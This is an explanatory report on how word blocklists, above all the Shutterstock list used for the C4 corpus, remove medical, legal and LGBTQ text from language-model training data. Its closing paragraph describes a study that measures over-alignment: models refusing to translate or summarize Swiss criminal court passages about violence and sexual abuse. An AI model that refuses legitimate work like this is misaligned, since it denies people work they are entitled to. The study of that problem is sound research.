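# What word blocklists remove from language-model training data

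## How a list of banned words came to filter training text

A word blocklist is a list of terms that a program searches for to hide, flag or delete the text containing them. People who build training data for language models have used blocklists to filter out obscene and hateful web pages. Under the strictest rule, the program deletes any document that contains even one listed word. The best-documented example is the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, a collection of English web pages that a Google team assembled in 2019 to train a model called T5. Researchers who later audited C4 found that its blocklist had also deleted ordinary pages about medicine, law and same-sex relationships.

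### Pretraining and the web archive

A language model learns to predict pieces of text from the text around them. Most of the learning happens in a first stage called pretraining, which needs a very large amount of text but no human labels, because the right answers are already in the text. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) introduced both the T5 model and the C4 dataset. The researchers hid 15% of the tokens (words or parts of words) in each passage and trained the model to fill them in. They then trained it further on smaller sets of examples for particular tasks, such as translation, summarizing and answering questions.

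Larger models can use more text, so training corpora grew with them. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) lists 16 gigabytes of training text for Google's 2018 model BERT and 745 gigabytes for T5. Nobody can write or select that much text by hand, so most developers turn to Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Around 2019 it yielded about 20 terabytes of extracted text a month. Its August 2026 crawl collected 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts in two weeks, according to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026).

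Raffel and colleagues found that most of the extracted text was not natural language but gibberish or boilerplate, such as menus, error messages and repeated passages. A model trained to predict this text would spend much of its training on boilerplate. Some cleaning is therefore standard, and the blocklist entered C4 as one of several cleaning rules.

### The Shutterstock list

The list is older than C4. Engineers at Shutterstock, a company that licenses stock images, made it for the company's search page, not for language models. The public repository dates from March 2012, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms' *List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*. The note that accompanies the files, Shutterstock's *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012), explains that the company uses the words to filter results from its autocomplete server and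 recommendation engine. Shutterstock chose the words by asking, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" It calls the choice subjective, adds that the answer varies with culture, language and place, and admits to guessing. It also invites readers to add words.

A list that includes too many words does little harm when it's used for a search box's autocomplete. If "sex" is on the list, the box won't complete that word, but a designer who needs a picture for a sex-education leaflet can still type the full query.

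The English list has about 400 entries. Bender and colleagues, who consulted it in January 2021, describe it as overwhelmingly words related to sex, with a handful of racial slurs and a few terms connected with white supremacy, such as "swastika" and "white power". *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), an audit of C4, mentions "porn" and "sex" alongside a homophobic slur and a racist slur. Slurs are offensive in most uses, but "sex" is the ordinary English word for its subject. Bender and colleagues also single out "twink", a gay slang term, and expect that suppressing it will weaken the influence of online spaces that LGBTQ people built for themselves.

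The list has versions in 28 languages, including Esperanto and Klingon. A later project, *LDNOOBW V2*, began as a continuation because, according to its notes, nobody maintains the original any more. It has nearly 13,000 English entries, many of them spelling variants invented to evade profanity filters. It keeps 51 doubtful words in a file separate from the main lists, under categories that include medical and anatomical terms, legislative terms and sexual orientation. *LDNOOBW V2* recommends using hard-coded lists as an additional quality criterion when filtering text, or as material for building a trained profanity filter.

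### How the C4 team used it

Raffel and colleagues started from the extracted text of Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. They describe their cleaning rules in this order:

1. Keep only lines that end in a period, an exclamation mark, a question mark or a closing quotation mark.
2. Discard pages with fewer than five sentences, and lines with fewer than three words.
3. Discard any page that contains any word on the Shutterstock list.
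4. Delete lines containing the word "Javascript", since many pages carry a notice telling visitors to switch it on.
5. Discard pages with the phrase "lorem ipsum", the dummy Latin that designers put in unfinished layouts.
6. Discard pages with a curly bracket, a character common in program code and rare in prose.
7. Where the same three sentences in a row occur more than once in the data, keep one copy.
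8. Discard pages that an automatic detector does not identify as English with a probability of at least 0.99.

About 750 gigabytes of text remained.

The program that carried out these steps defines the third rule more exactly than the paper does. A copy of it survives in the records of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. The code first drops the lines of a page that fail the punctuation and length tests. It then searches each remaining line for a listed word with no letter directly before or after it, so it matches the "sex" in "same-sex marriage" but not in "Sussex". A listed word in a menu or an unpunctuated headline has no effect, since the code has already dropped that line. A single match in any remaining line removes the whole page, regardless of its length or what the rest of it is about.

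Raffel and colleagues justify the rule in half a sentence, listing offensive language with placeholder text and source code as content unlikely to help with any of the tasks they had in mind. Their argument is about usefulness and does not depend on any claim that a model trained on such pages would be harmful.

The best account of why the team chose this particular list comes from a July 2022 interview with one of C4's creators, unnamed, in *9 Ways To See A Dataset* (Orr, 2023). The team wanted a corpus that outsiders could use, so Google's lawyers restricted the team to public resources. This ruled out Google's own crawl of the web, and Google would not let the team publish an exclusion list of its own either. None of the nine engineers working on T5 was "the dataset person", and none felt able to decide on everyone's behalf what counts as harmful content. Using a ready-made public list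 left that decision to somebody else. The creator called it "the best bad option" and described the loss of text by and about marginalized people as "somewhat expected but not intended".

This is one person's recollection, about three years after the event, and the other eight team members might remember it differently. If it is right, the team relied on the judgment of Shutterstock's engineers, who had chosen the 400 words to block search suggestions that would embarrass the photo library, not to filter training data.

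### Three public versions of C4

Google released the code for building C4 but not the text, again on its lawyers' instructions, according to Orr. Running the code cost thousands of dollars, so Dodge and colleagues produced the corpus themselves and put it online in three versions, with the following sizes.

| Version | Filters applied | Documents | Tokens | Size (compressed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
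| C4.EN.NOCLEAN | English detection only | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion | 2.3 TB |
| C4.EN.NOBLOCKLIST | All except the word blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion | 380 GB |
| C4.EN | All | 365 million | 156 billion | 305 GB |

A document here is the text from one web address. The sizes are for compressed files, which is why C4.EN is 305 gigabytes rather than 750.

The second and third versions are the most useful to compare. The Allen Institute for AI, which hosts the files, describes them as exactly the same except that the "badwords filter" is off in one. Very few corpora allow such a comparison, because their builders seldom keep the text they filter out.

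The ordinary cleaning rules account for most of the reduction, removing nearly two thirds of the documents before the blocklist has any effect. How much the blocklist then removes depends on whether the loss is measured in documents or tokens. Hugging Face's more exact counts are 393.8 million documents without the list and 365.2 million with it, a loss of about 28.6 million, or 7%. In tokens, the loss is 42 billion out of 198 billion, or 21%. The token share is larger because the deleted pages were long. They averaged roughly 1,500 tokens each, compared with about 430 for the pages that stayed.

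### Other ways to filter a corpus

Word lists are one of several methods of keeping unwanted material out of a corpus, and a finding about one method may not hold for another. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) reviewed 55 technical reports on English language models and related datasets and sorted the filtering strategies into eight categories. Four kinds of filter come up repeatedly in research on this subject.

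A word blocklist matches strings of letters, regardless of what a word means in context. C4's version deletes any page that contains a match, but a dataset builder can also apply a list to single sentences, as Stranisci and Hardmeier do in their tests, or just record the match as a warning.

A URL blocklist removes every page from the sites on it, whatever the page contains. The blocklist for RefinedWeb, the corpus behind the Falcon models, was compiled partly automatically.

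A toxicity classifier is a model trained on labeled examples to score how offensive a text is. The dataset's builder picks a cutoff and discards any text that scores above it, so the same classifier can be strict or lenient. Perspective API, a scoring service from Google, is a common choice.

A quality filter keeps text that resembles a reference collection and drops the rest, without checking for offensive content. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to find the Common Crawl pages most similar to a collection made up of Wikipedia, books, and pages that Reddit users had linked to. This kind of filter can still remove a lot of text by or about a particular group if such text is scarce in the reference collection. Bender and colleagues point out that nobody had measured what GPT-3's filter removed besides unintelligible pages.

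Developers often combine these methods. The report on Google's Gemma models, for example, mentions both heuristics and classifiers, without details of either.

### Two questions about a filter

Critics of word blocklists usually make two claims. The first is that blocklists cause collateral removal, meaning that they delete text their users never meant to target. Anyone can test this by comparing C4.EN with C4.EN.NOBLOCKLIST and reading what was removed. The second is that training on the filtered text makes a model worse, perhaps because it handles some dialects or subjects badly. Testing this requires training models that differ only in the filter and comparing their performance, which costs far more than comparing the two datasets.

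Dodge and colleagues write that models will perform poorly on text from and about minorities as "a direct consequence" of removing such text from the training data. This is plausible, but their evidence shows only that the blocklist removes the text. They did not train one model with the blocklist and another without it.

Raffel and colleagues tested their filters by pretraining the same model on C4 and on a 6.1-terabyte version of the crawl filtered only by language detection. The model trained on the second version scored lower on all seven of their measures, for example 68.04 against 71.36 on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, and 78.78 against 80.88 on SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension. The cleaning as a whole helped, but the second version lacked all the other rules at once, from the punctuation test to the removal of duplicates, so it is unclear from the scores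 whether the blocklist raised them, lowered them or had no effect. The seven measures cover general language understanding, summarizing, question answering and translation, and none was designed to test the model on the kinds of page that the blocklist had deleted.

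## Why a single-word rule removes documents it was not aimed at

C4's blocklist rule deletes any page that contains a listed word, regardless of what the word means in context or who wrote the page. Some of the resulting errors are predictable from the rule and the list alone.

### Long documents

Suppose that every word in a document has the same small chance, p, of being on the list, regardless of the words around it. The chance that a given word is not on the list is 1 − p, and the chance that none of n words is on it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The rule keeps a document only in that case, so the chance of removal is

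1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a rule required two matches instead of one, the chance of removing a document would be 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. The table gives the chance under each rule for p = 1 in 10,000. The page length in its last row is close to the maximum that C4's code accepts, 190,000 characters.

| Words in document | Removed after one match | Removed after two matches |
|---|---|---|
| 430 | 4% | 0.1% |
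| 1,500 | 14% | 1% |
| 5,000 | 39% | 9% |
| 30,000 | 95% | 80% |

The rate of listed words is the same in every row, and only the length changes. Some real text has a higher rate. In *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021) found a word from their blocklist in 2.3% of the examples in the One Billion Word Benchmark, a test set of separate sentences from news. At that rate, a 20-sentence article would have a 37% chance of containing at least one listed word if its sentences were independent of one another. Their list came from Carnegie Mellon University and is longer than C4's, so the figure does not apply to C4.

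The pages the blocklist deleted from C4 were, on average, more than three times as long as those that stayed. Dodge and colleagues rounded their token counts to the nearest billion, so the average for the deleted pages is between about 1,430 and 1,500 tokens.

Length alone could produce a gap this large. When p is small, a page's chance of removal is almost proportional to its length, so a 1,000-word page is about twice as likely to be removed as a 500-word page. The removed pages then have an average length of about m(1 + c²), where m is the average length of all pages before filtering and c is the standard deviation of page length divided by m. For C4, m is about 500 tokens, so c would have to be 1.4 or somewhat more to produce this gap. That is plausible because most web pages are short and a few run to tens of thousands of words, but the published totals don't include the spread in page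 length.

Subject matter could also explain the gap. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, measured the documents in C4 and in the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection from 22 sources. Books were the longest documents and scored highest on a toxicity classifier, yet their text was high quality. Novels are long, and many contain sex and swearing. Separating the two explanations would require comparing long and short pages on the same subject.

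The formula also assumes that listed words are spread evenly, but a page that uses "sex" once is likely to use it again. For a given overall frequency, this clustering puts the matches on fewer pages, so the rule removes fewer pages than the formula predicts. Whether a page is removed then depends more on its subject than on its length.

A one-match rule removes little more pornography than a two-match rule. If one word in 50 on a 430-word pornographic page is on the list, the one-match rule removes more than 99.9% of such pages and the two-match rule removes 99.8%. The one-match rule also removes 4% of clean pages of the same length, compared with 0.1% for the two-match rule. However, the two-match rule keeps a hateful page with only one listed word, such as a slur.

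Several later projects have moved away from the one-match rule. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which filtered out text about dangerous biology, required two or more blocked terms before a document was rejected or passed to a trained classifier. A count of two still affects long documents most, as the table shows. A ratio of listed words to all words avoids this. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023), a multilingual collection, used lists edited by native speakers and discarded documents with a high ratio, about 1% in each language. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a German model for phones, also used a ratio, to avoid losing documents with only isolated profane terms. A ratio works less well on short pages, where one listed word in 50 already makes 2%.

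### Words with several meanings

Early obscenity filters searched for strings of letters even inside other words. In April 1996 AOL's filter stopped people in the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts, because the town's name contains an obscene word. Filters that replaced words instead of blocking them turned "classic" into "clbuttic", one of several such errors listed in *Obscenity Filters*, a Coding Horror post by the programmer Jeff Atwood. The usual fix is to match only whole words, as C4's code does. Atwood objects that this can still block the name of the great tit, a common European bird.

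In the copy of the C4 code that accompanies Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for C4*, the whole-word test matches a listed word only if it has a character other than the letters a to z on each side. A digit or an accented letter counts as such a character. A listed word at the start of a line has no character before it, so the test misses it. A page can therefore be kept with "Sex" as the first word of a paragraph, although the same word in the middle of a sentence would get the page removed.

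Whole-word matching is harder where there are no spaces. Web addresses run words together, and in 2004 the designer of RomansInSussex.co.uk, a site for schoolchildren whose address contains "sex", found that many libraries and schools blocked it. The pipeline in *FLUX* (2026) applies three word lists to web addresses. Words on the "strict" list count only between delimiters, words on the "hard" list count anywhere in the address, and words on the "soft" list must match twice before the pipeline rejects a page. Chinese also has no spaces between words. The character 幹 can be vulgar, but it also means "do" or "work" and is part of a word for branches.

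Even a rule that matches only whole words removes unrelated documents when the word has more than one use. "Sex" appears in clinical reports that give a patient's age and sex, in statutes against sex discrimination and in textbooks on sex chromosomes. "White power" is a white supremacist slogan, but the phrase can also describe a white power cable. A page containing "swastika" may be neo-Nazi propaganda, a history of Nazi Germany, a guide to Hindu temples or a notice from Swastika, a community in northern Ontario. Surnames can also match a blocked word. In 2008 the American news site OneNewsNow, whose software replaced "gay" with "homosexual", carried a report that called the sprinter Tyson Gay "Tyson Homosexual".

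Some words in older text have meanings that are now rare. Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity of the Commons*, found many instances of "bitch" in one set of historical newspapers, where it always referred to a female dog or another animal. They also point out that a writer may print a slur to discuss it. A dictionary entry for a slur or a court judgment that quotes an abuser has to include the word, so C4's rule deletes these documents as well as abusive ones.

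Some list makers allow for context. A profanity module for the programming language Perl, documented in Arch Linux's *Regexp::Common::profanity*, deliberately leaves out correct anatomical terms and has a separate pattern for words that are offensive only in certain contexts. C4's rule treats every entry on its list the same way. A trained classifier does not necessarily do better either. The one that Arnett and colleagues tried on historical documents tended to give higher toxicity scores to text with many capital letters and seemed oversensitive to words such as "fear" and "army".

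### Identity words on the lists

Some lists include the ordinary names of groups of people. *Revisiting Queer Minorities in Lexicons* (Ramesh, Kumar and KhudaBukhsh, 2022) compared twelve English lists of inappropriate words with 115 terms for gender and sexual minorities. Two annotators had agreed that 28 of the terms were pejorative and 87 were not. The table shows how many of each appear on five of the lists, calculated from the paper's percentages.

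| List | Entries | Non-pejorative terms (of 87) | Pejorative terms (of 28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon | 1,383 | 14 | 13 |
| HurtLex | 5,963 | 6 | 7 |
| Hatebase | 1,522 | 2 | 8 |
| Google Profanity Words | 451 | 0 | 8 |
| Shutterstock (used for C4) | 403 | 0 | 5 |

Across the twelve lists, "gay" and "queer" appear more often than "whores". Ramesh and colleagues argue that such lists fail to distinguish words for the targets of abuse from words that abusers use. A moderator looking for attacks on gay people has good reason to search for "gay" if somebody then reads the results. But a program that deletes every match also removes gay people's own writing and most news about them.

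The Shutterstock list contains none of the 87 non-pejorative terms, so "gay" or "lesbian" alone does not delete a page from C4. If the blocklist removes a page about a gay couple's wedding, the page must contain some other listed word. "Sex" is an obvious candidate, because the code finds it in "same-sex". Keeping identity words off a list therefore does not protect pages about the people they describe if those pages also tend to contain other listed words.

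Editing a blocklist before using it prevents the crudest errors. Ngo and colleagues removed words such as "asian" and "canadian" from the Carnegie Mellon list so that it would not filter out mentions of people by identity.

### Reclaimed slurs and everyday swearing

The meaning of some words depends on who is speaking. The Shutterstock list includes a respelled form of a racial slur that many Black Americans use among themselves. Dodge and colleagues cite research that people find it less offensive from a Black speaker than from a white one. Ramesh and colleagues report that parts of the queer community have reclaimed some words that others use against them. They add that "gay", which they class as non-pejorative, can be an insult. A blocklist will make some mistakes whether or not it includes these words.

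A filter could in principle take the speaker into account, but only if it knew who wrote each page. Dodge and colleagues consider identifying a web page's author infeasible and ethically questionable. C4's records contain only the text, the address and a timestamp, so the information needed to interpret a reclaimed word is usually missing.

Ordinary swearing raises a similar problem, because friends swear at each other in fun and people swear for emphasis or in pain. Dodge and colleagues note that impoliteness can help people get along. The rule can remove a support forum page where one member curses an illness as easily as a page of insults. How often this happens depends on how freely a community swears in writing, which is a matter of custom and a poor indicator of hostility.

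### Harmful text that the list misses

A writer can attack a group without using any listed word. Dodge and colleagues mention microaggressions (small, often indirect slights) and innuendo as examples. Ngo and colleagues wrote sample sentences to represent the rhetoric they wanted to remove, and one of them, "Social justice warriors hate the white race," contains no obscenity or slur.

Ngo and colleagues used these sentences to look for harmful pages that a blocklist misses. They had a language model estimate how likely each sentence was to follow the opening of a document, and marked the documents with high estimates for removal. Eleven of their colleagues then labeled samples and judged 9.43% of the documents marked for removal to be harmful, compared with 0.66% of those marked to keep. The method depends less on particular words than a blocklist does, but it also removes many documents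 it was not aimed at. Of the documents marked for removal, 83% were non-harmful and almost 6% explained or opposed harmful views.

A blocklist can also miss a word because of its spelling. C4's code looks for the exact letters, so a slur with an asterisk in place of a vowel does not match. Dodge and colleagues print two slurs this way in their audit, and neither would have triggered the filter, although "porn" and "sex" in the same sentence would. The rule therefore removes a document in which a historian quotes a slur in full, but not one in which a hostile writer spells the same slur with an asterisk.

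Adding words and spelling variants to the list, as *LDNOOBW V2* does, can reduce the misses, but each addition raises p in the formula and so increases the number of harmless pages that match. The same problem arose in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which used a list to remove text about AI systems that turn against people. The researchers labeled 529 documents, 230 of which were of the kind they wanted to remove. They aimed to catch all 230 (100% recall) while filtering less than 10% of the training data. The finished list, with terms such as "Superintelligence" and "The Terminator", also caught documents about science, software, ecology and government. In an experiment on the effects of such text, missing a document may do more harm than losing a page about ecology. Someone building a general corpus has less reason to accept that tradeoff.

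### Unequal removal without unequal harm

These errors affect some writers more than others. A small invented example shows how one rule can remove far more of one group's text than another's, even when both groups publish the same amount of harmful material.

Groups A and B each publish 10,000 pages, and 2% of the pages in each group are harmful. A word on the blocklist appears on 60% of the harmful pages in both groups, but on 5% of group A's harmless pages and 30% of group B's. Group B's rate may be higher because the group swears more casually, writes longer pages or often discusses a subject whose ordinary name is on the list.

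| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful pages removed | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 |
| Harmless pages removed | 490 of 9,800 | 2,940 of 9,800 |
| Removal rate | 6.1% | 30.6% |
| Harmful share of removed pages | 20% | 4% |
| Harmful share of remaining pages | 0.9% | 1.2% |

In symbols, let h be the share of a group's pages that are harmful, s the share of harmful pages with a listed word, and f the share of harmless pages with one. The removal rate is hs + (1 − h)f. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for reasoning backward from evidence to its cause, gives the chance that a removed page was harmful:

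hs / (hs + (1 − h)f)

This quantity is the filter's precision. For a given h, it depends on the ratio of s to f, so doubling f lowers it as much as halving s. The removal rate depends much more on f than on s because harmful pages are rare. Group B loses five times as many pages as group A, and its pages that contain a listed word are about a fifth as likely to be harmful as group A's.

In the last row of the table, both groups began with the same proportion of harmful pages, but the filter removed so many of group B's harmless pages that B's remaining text has a higher harmful share than group A's. A model trained on the remaining pages would get less text from group B, and that text would be slightly less representative of how the group writes.

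Dodge and colleagues measured large differences in removal rates between dialects of English. Such differences can arise, as they do here, when no group publishes more harmful content than another, but they would also arise if one group did. Removal rates alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right, so someone has to read a sample of the removed pages from each group.

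## Comparing C4 with and without the word list: topics and identity mentions

The word list removed about 28.6 million pages from C4, too many to read. Dodge and colleagues sorted a sample of the removed pages by topic, measured which groups of people the removed pages tended to mention, and read a few dozen of them.

### Topics of the removed pages

The researchers drew 100,000 removed pages at random and used a method called TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) to turn each page into a list of numbers, one for each word. In its usual form, the score of a word on a page is

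tf × log(N / df)

where tf is the number of times the word occurs on the page, N is the number of pages in the sample and df is the number of pages containing the word. "The" is on almost every page, so N/df is close to 1, its logarithm is close to 0, and the word hardly counts. A word found on only 100 of the 100,000 pages has an N/df of 1,000. If it occurs five times on one page, its score there is 5 × ln(1,000), or about 35. Two pages that share many unusual words end up with similar lists of numbers.

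Dodge and colleagues compressed these lists into fewer dimensions and grouped the pages with the k-means algorithm. It starts with a chosen number of center points, in this case 50, and assigns each page to the nearest one. It then moves each center to the average position of its pages and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The algorithm is given no topics in advance, so a person looks at the most characteristic words of each group, or cluster, and decides what it is about.

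Sixteen of the 50 clusters were largely sexual, and they held 31% of the sampled pages. Other clusters were about medicine and health, science, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care. If the sample is representative, about 8.9 million of the removed pages belong to the sexual clusters and 19.7 million to the other clusters. With 100,000 pages sampled, the sampling error is about 0.3 percentage points either way.

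The meaning of the clusters is more uncertain. A label describes the typical page in a cluster but may be wrong for many others. A sex-education leaflet could easily end up in a sexual cluster, and an advertisement for potency pills in a medical one. K-means assigns every page to a cluster, even if the page fits none of them well, and the boundaries would have been different with 30 or 100 clusters. TF-IDF also ignores word order, so an attack on gay people and a reply to it may have similar vectors.

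The other 69% of pages therefore can't be assumed to be harmless. Dodge and colleagues report that some clusters corresponded to hate speech, which the blocklist was supposed to catch, but they don't say how many clusters did or what share of the pages they held. They also warn that even human annotators would struggle to agree completely on which pages are inappropriate. The clusters do show that the list removed pages on a wide range of subjects, including some that few people would guess from reading the list.

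### Identity mentions

To find out whether the list was more likely to remove pages that mention particular groups, Dodge and colleagues wrote 22 search patterns for words about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. One pattern, for example, matches "jew", "jews" and "jewish". For each pattern they calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between a mention and removal. PMI compares how often two things occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

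PMI(x; y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Here p(x) is the share of pages with the mention, p(y) is the share of pages the list removes, and p(x, y) is the share of pages that have the mention and are removed. If mentions and removal are unrelated, the fraction equals 1 and the PMI is 0. A positive PMI means that the list removes pages with the mention at a higher rate than pages overall.

Suppose a corpus has 10,000 pages, the list removes 700 of them (7%), and 200 pages mention "lesbian". If removal were unrelated to the word, the list would be expected to remove 14 of those 200. If it removes 70, the fraction is 0.007 / (0.02 × 0.07) = 5, and the PMI is ln 5, or about 1.6. Dividing the removal rate for pages that mention "lesbian" (35%) by the overall rate (7%) also gives 5.

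In C4, "lesbian" and "gay" had the highest PMI, followed by "heterosexual", "homosexual" and "bisexual". Words for racial and ethnic groups ranked lower, and "latina" and its variants ranked highest among them. "European", "white", "straight" and "Christian" ranked lowest.

"Heterosexual" ranks high even though it names a majority. "Straight" can mean the same thing but ranks near the bottom, presumably because on most pages it describes lines, roads or hair. The ranking seems to depend heavily on how often a word appears on pages that discuss sex, which is consistent with the absence of both "gay" and "lesbian" from the Shutterstock list. Pornographic sites also use "lesbian", "gay" and "latina" as category labels, which would raise the PMI of these words even if the list removed no pages written by the people they describe.

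A low PMI is not good evidence that the list spared a group. The pattern for "black" matches black coffee as well as Black people, and the many irrelevant matches pull its PMI toward zero. Dodge and colleagues tested dialects separately and found that the list removed African American English at a much higher rate than white-aligned English.

Long pages are more likely to contain both an identity word and a listed one, so length alone gives most identity words a positive PMI. PMI also reflects the rate at which pages containing a word were removed, not the number removed. The list may well have removed more pages containing "man" than pages containing "lesbian", because "man" is much more common.

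A newer audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), ran the same Shutterstock list and three other filters over English sentences from a 2024 Common Crawl snapshot. It looked at how often each filter flagged sentences that mention people of different genders and origins. The figures below are for the Shutterstock list.

| Sentences that mention | Flagged by the Shutterstock list |
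|---|---|
| Transgender people | 76.8% |
| Cisgender people | 48.5% |
| Women | 61.4% |
| Men | 47.3% |
| Non-binary people | 66.9% |
| Central Americans | 99.3% |

These percentages are high because the researchers calculated them only for the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. The list flags about three quarters of the sentences about transgender people in that set, not three quarters of everything written about them. A group's percentage can therefore be high because the list flags it often or because the other filters rarely do. The figure for Central Americans is so close to 100% that it may come from a few phrases repeated on similar pages, since the analysis included any region with at least 50 sentences. Still, the gap between transgender and cisgender mentions is in the same direction as in the C4 results, in text from five years later.

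### A hand check of pages mentioning "lesbian" and "gay"

PMI does not distinguish a pornographic page from a wedding announcement, so Dodge and colleagues also read a random sample of 50 removed pages mentioning "lesbian" and "gay". They classed 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages as "non-offensive or non-sexual", presumably meaning neither offensive nor sexual. Several of the removed pages were about same-sex relationships, including marriage and dating. But most of the pages, 78% and 64% respectively, were offensive, sexual or both.

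Their wording leaves it unclear whether they read 50 pages for each word or 50 in total. The percentages fit 50 for each word, which would mean 11 harmless "lesbian" pages and 18 harmless "gay" pages. They don't fit 50 pages split evenly between the two words, because 22% of 25 is not a whole number. The table gives approximate 95% confidence intervals for both readings.

| Pages mentioning | Neither offensive nor sexual | Interval if 50 pages per word | Interval if 25 pages per word |
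|---|---|---|---|
| "Lesbian" | 22% | 13% to 35% | 10% to 41% |
| "Gay" | 36% | 24% to 50% | 20% to 55% |

On either reading, a substantial minority of these removals were mistakes. The sample is too small to show that the list makes more mistakes on "gay" pages than on "lesbian" pages.

The category "offensive or sexual" is also broad. A frank page of advice on safer sex is sexual, so a reader applying the category literally would count its removal as correct. Someone who wanted to remove only pornography and abuse would probably find more mistakes in the same 50 pages. The check also does not measure what share of all harmless pages about gay people the list deleted, because that depends on how many such pages stayed in C4.

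Stranisci and colleagues' annotators were much more critical of filters. Two linguistics students judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged. They agreed with each other on 85% of the sentences. This result is hard to compare with Dodge and colleagues' result. The students saw single sentences, and a sentence containing "sex" can look innocent even when the rest of its page is pornographic. The sentences came disproportionately from cases where the automated systems disagreed with one another, which are likely to be the doubtful ones. The 88.5% also covers all four filters, not just the Shutterstock list. And the students had to weigh the harm of keeping a text against the harm of removing it, while Dodge and colleagues asked only whether a page was offensive or sexual.

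### Medical and sex-education pages

Medicine is probably the most worrying topic in the clusters, since people ask language models about their health. The clusters show that the list removed some medical pages, but not what fraction of them, because the sample contains only removed pages.

Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of the removed pages, about 570,000, were medical. If C4.EN.NOBLOCKLIST had 20 million medical pages, the list removed about 3% of them, leaving plenty for training. If it had 2 million, the list removed 29%. Both cases are consistent with the same clusters. The removal rate could also be low for medicine in general but very high for one branch, such as sexual health.

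Nobody appears to have published such a rate since 2021, either for medicine as a whole or for sexual health, breast and reproductive medicine, HIV, sex education or harm reduction (advice that makes drug use less dangerous). Other researchers have deliberately removed medical text to see what a model loses, but their experiments do not measure how much medical text C4's list removed.

The nearest thing to a count comes from *Zyda* (Tokpanov, Millidge and colleagues, 2024), which filtered several existing corpora with a short list of sexual keywords. One of these corpora was peS2o, a collection of 38.8 million academic papers. The keyword filters removed 24,582 of the papers, or 0.06%, which was more than half of everything the project's filters removed from peS2o. The keyword filters were much more lenient than C4's rule because they removed a document only if it contained many of the keywords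 or if the keywords made up a large enough fraction of its text. A rule that deletes any paper with a single match would remove more, but the published figures don't show how many more.

Tokpanov and colleagues adjusted their filters until about 20% of the removed documents seemed unobjectionable. They worked mostly on the Pile and checked the other corpora only briefly. The error rate for academic papers is probably far higher than 20%, because collections of them contain very little pornography. Most of the 24,582 papers are probably research on sexuality, reproduction or related subjects.

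Researchers have directly measured how much health information another kind of filter blocks. PBS (2002) reported a health policy foundation's tests of software from six companies, covering the products that schools and libraries used most. The filters blocked 1.4% of health sites at the least restrictive setting, 5% at the intermediate setting and 24% at the strictest. An average over all health sites would have hidden most of the loss in searches for "condoms", "safe sex" and "gay". In those searches, the filters blocked about a tenth of the non-pornographic results at the least restrictive setting and between 20% and 27% at the intermediate one.

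These were commercial products for blocking websites, so the percentages do not carry over to C4. The method does, and the public versions of C4 make it fairly cheap to repeat:

1. Collect pages on each health topic from C4.EN.NOBLOCKLIST. The selection should not depend on words that might be on the blocklist. One way is to take all the pages from a fixed set of clinics, health agencies and charities, since C4 records each page's address.
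2. Look up each address in C4.EN. The share of missing pages is the removal rate for that topic.
3. Do the same for topics such as dentistry or heart disease, where listed words should be rarer, and compare pages of similar length. Otherwise, long clinical guidelines would make the list look more biased against a topic than it is.
4. Record which word triggered each removal, and read a few hundred of the removed pages to confirm that they are about health and are not spam.

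The computer can check every page in steps 2 and 3, so only the reading in step 4 involves sampling. With 400 pages per topic, the margin of error would be at most about five percentage points. Counting tokens as well as pages would be useful, because losing one long guideline may matter more than losing ten short news items.

The removal affected T5's vocabulary, the fixed set of pieces into which the model splits text. T5's developers built the English part of that vocabulary from the filtered version of C4. The filter was meant to remove every page containing "sex", so the word did not get a piece of its own, and Dodge and colleagues note that T5 splits it into "s" and "ex". The split alone does not show that T5 handles the word poorly, because language models routinely process words made of several pieces.

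### Legal pages

Dodge and colleagues found clusters of legal and political pages, and they mention legislative discussions of same-sex marriage among the harmless text that the list removed. They give no removal rate, as with medicine. Two studies of legal text help explain why it would contain words on the list.

Henderson, Krass and colleagues (2022) assembled *Pile of Law*, a dataset of 256 gigabytes of mostly American legal and administrative documents. They point out that professional rules forbid judges and lawyers to use slurs, but judges commonly spell out obscene or abusive words when they quote evidence. In a harassment case, the court may have to rule on the exact words. Henderson and colleagues conclude that simple word lists would remove too much legal text.

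They tested toxicity classifiers and other scoring tools on their collection, but not the Shutterstock list. These tools also had problems. All four gave a higher score to a sentence from *Loving v. Virginia* describing the ban on interracial marriage that the Supreme Court struck down than to a sentence from *Dred Scott v. Sandford*, which denied citizenship to the descendants of enslaved people. One tool scored them 0.94 and 0.54. A strict cutoff could therefore delete *Loving*, a landmark civil rights ruling, and keep *Dred Scott*, one of the most racist decisions in American history.

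The Shutterstock list matches passages in Swiss court records. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) wanted passages about violence and sexual abuse to test whether language models would refuse to translate or summarize them. They took more than 15,000 documents from the criminal division of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court and kept the 648 paragraphs that were longer than 1,000 characters and contained a word from the list, which has German, French and Italian versions.

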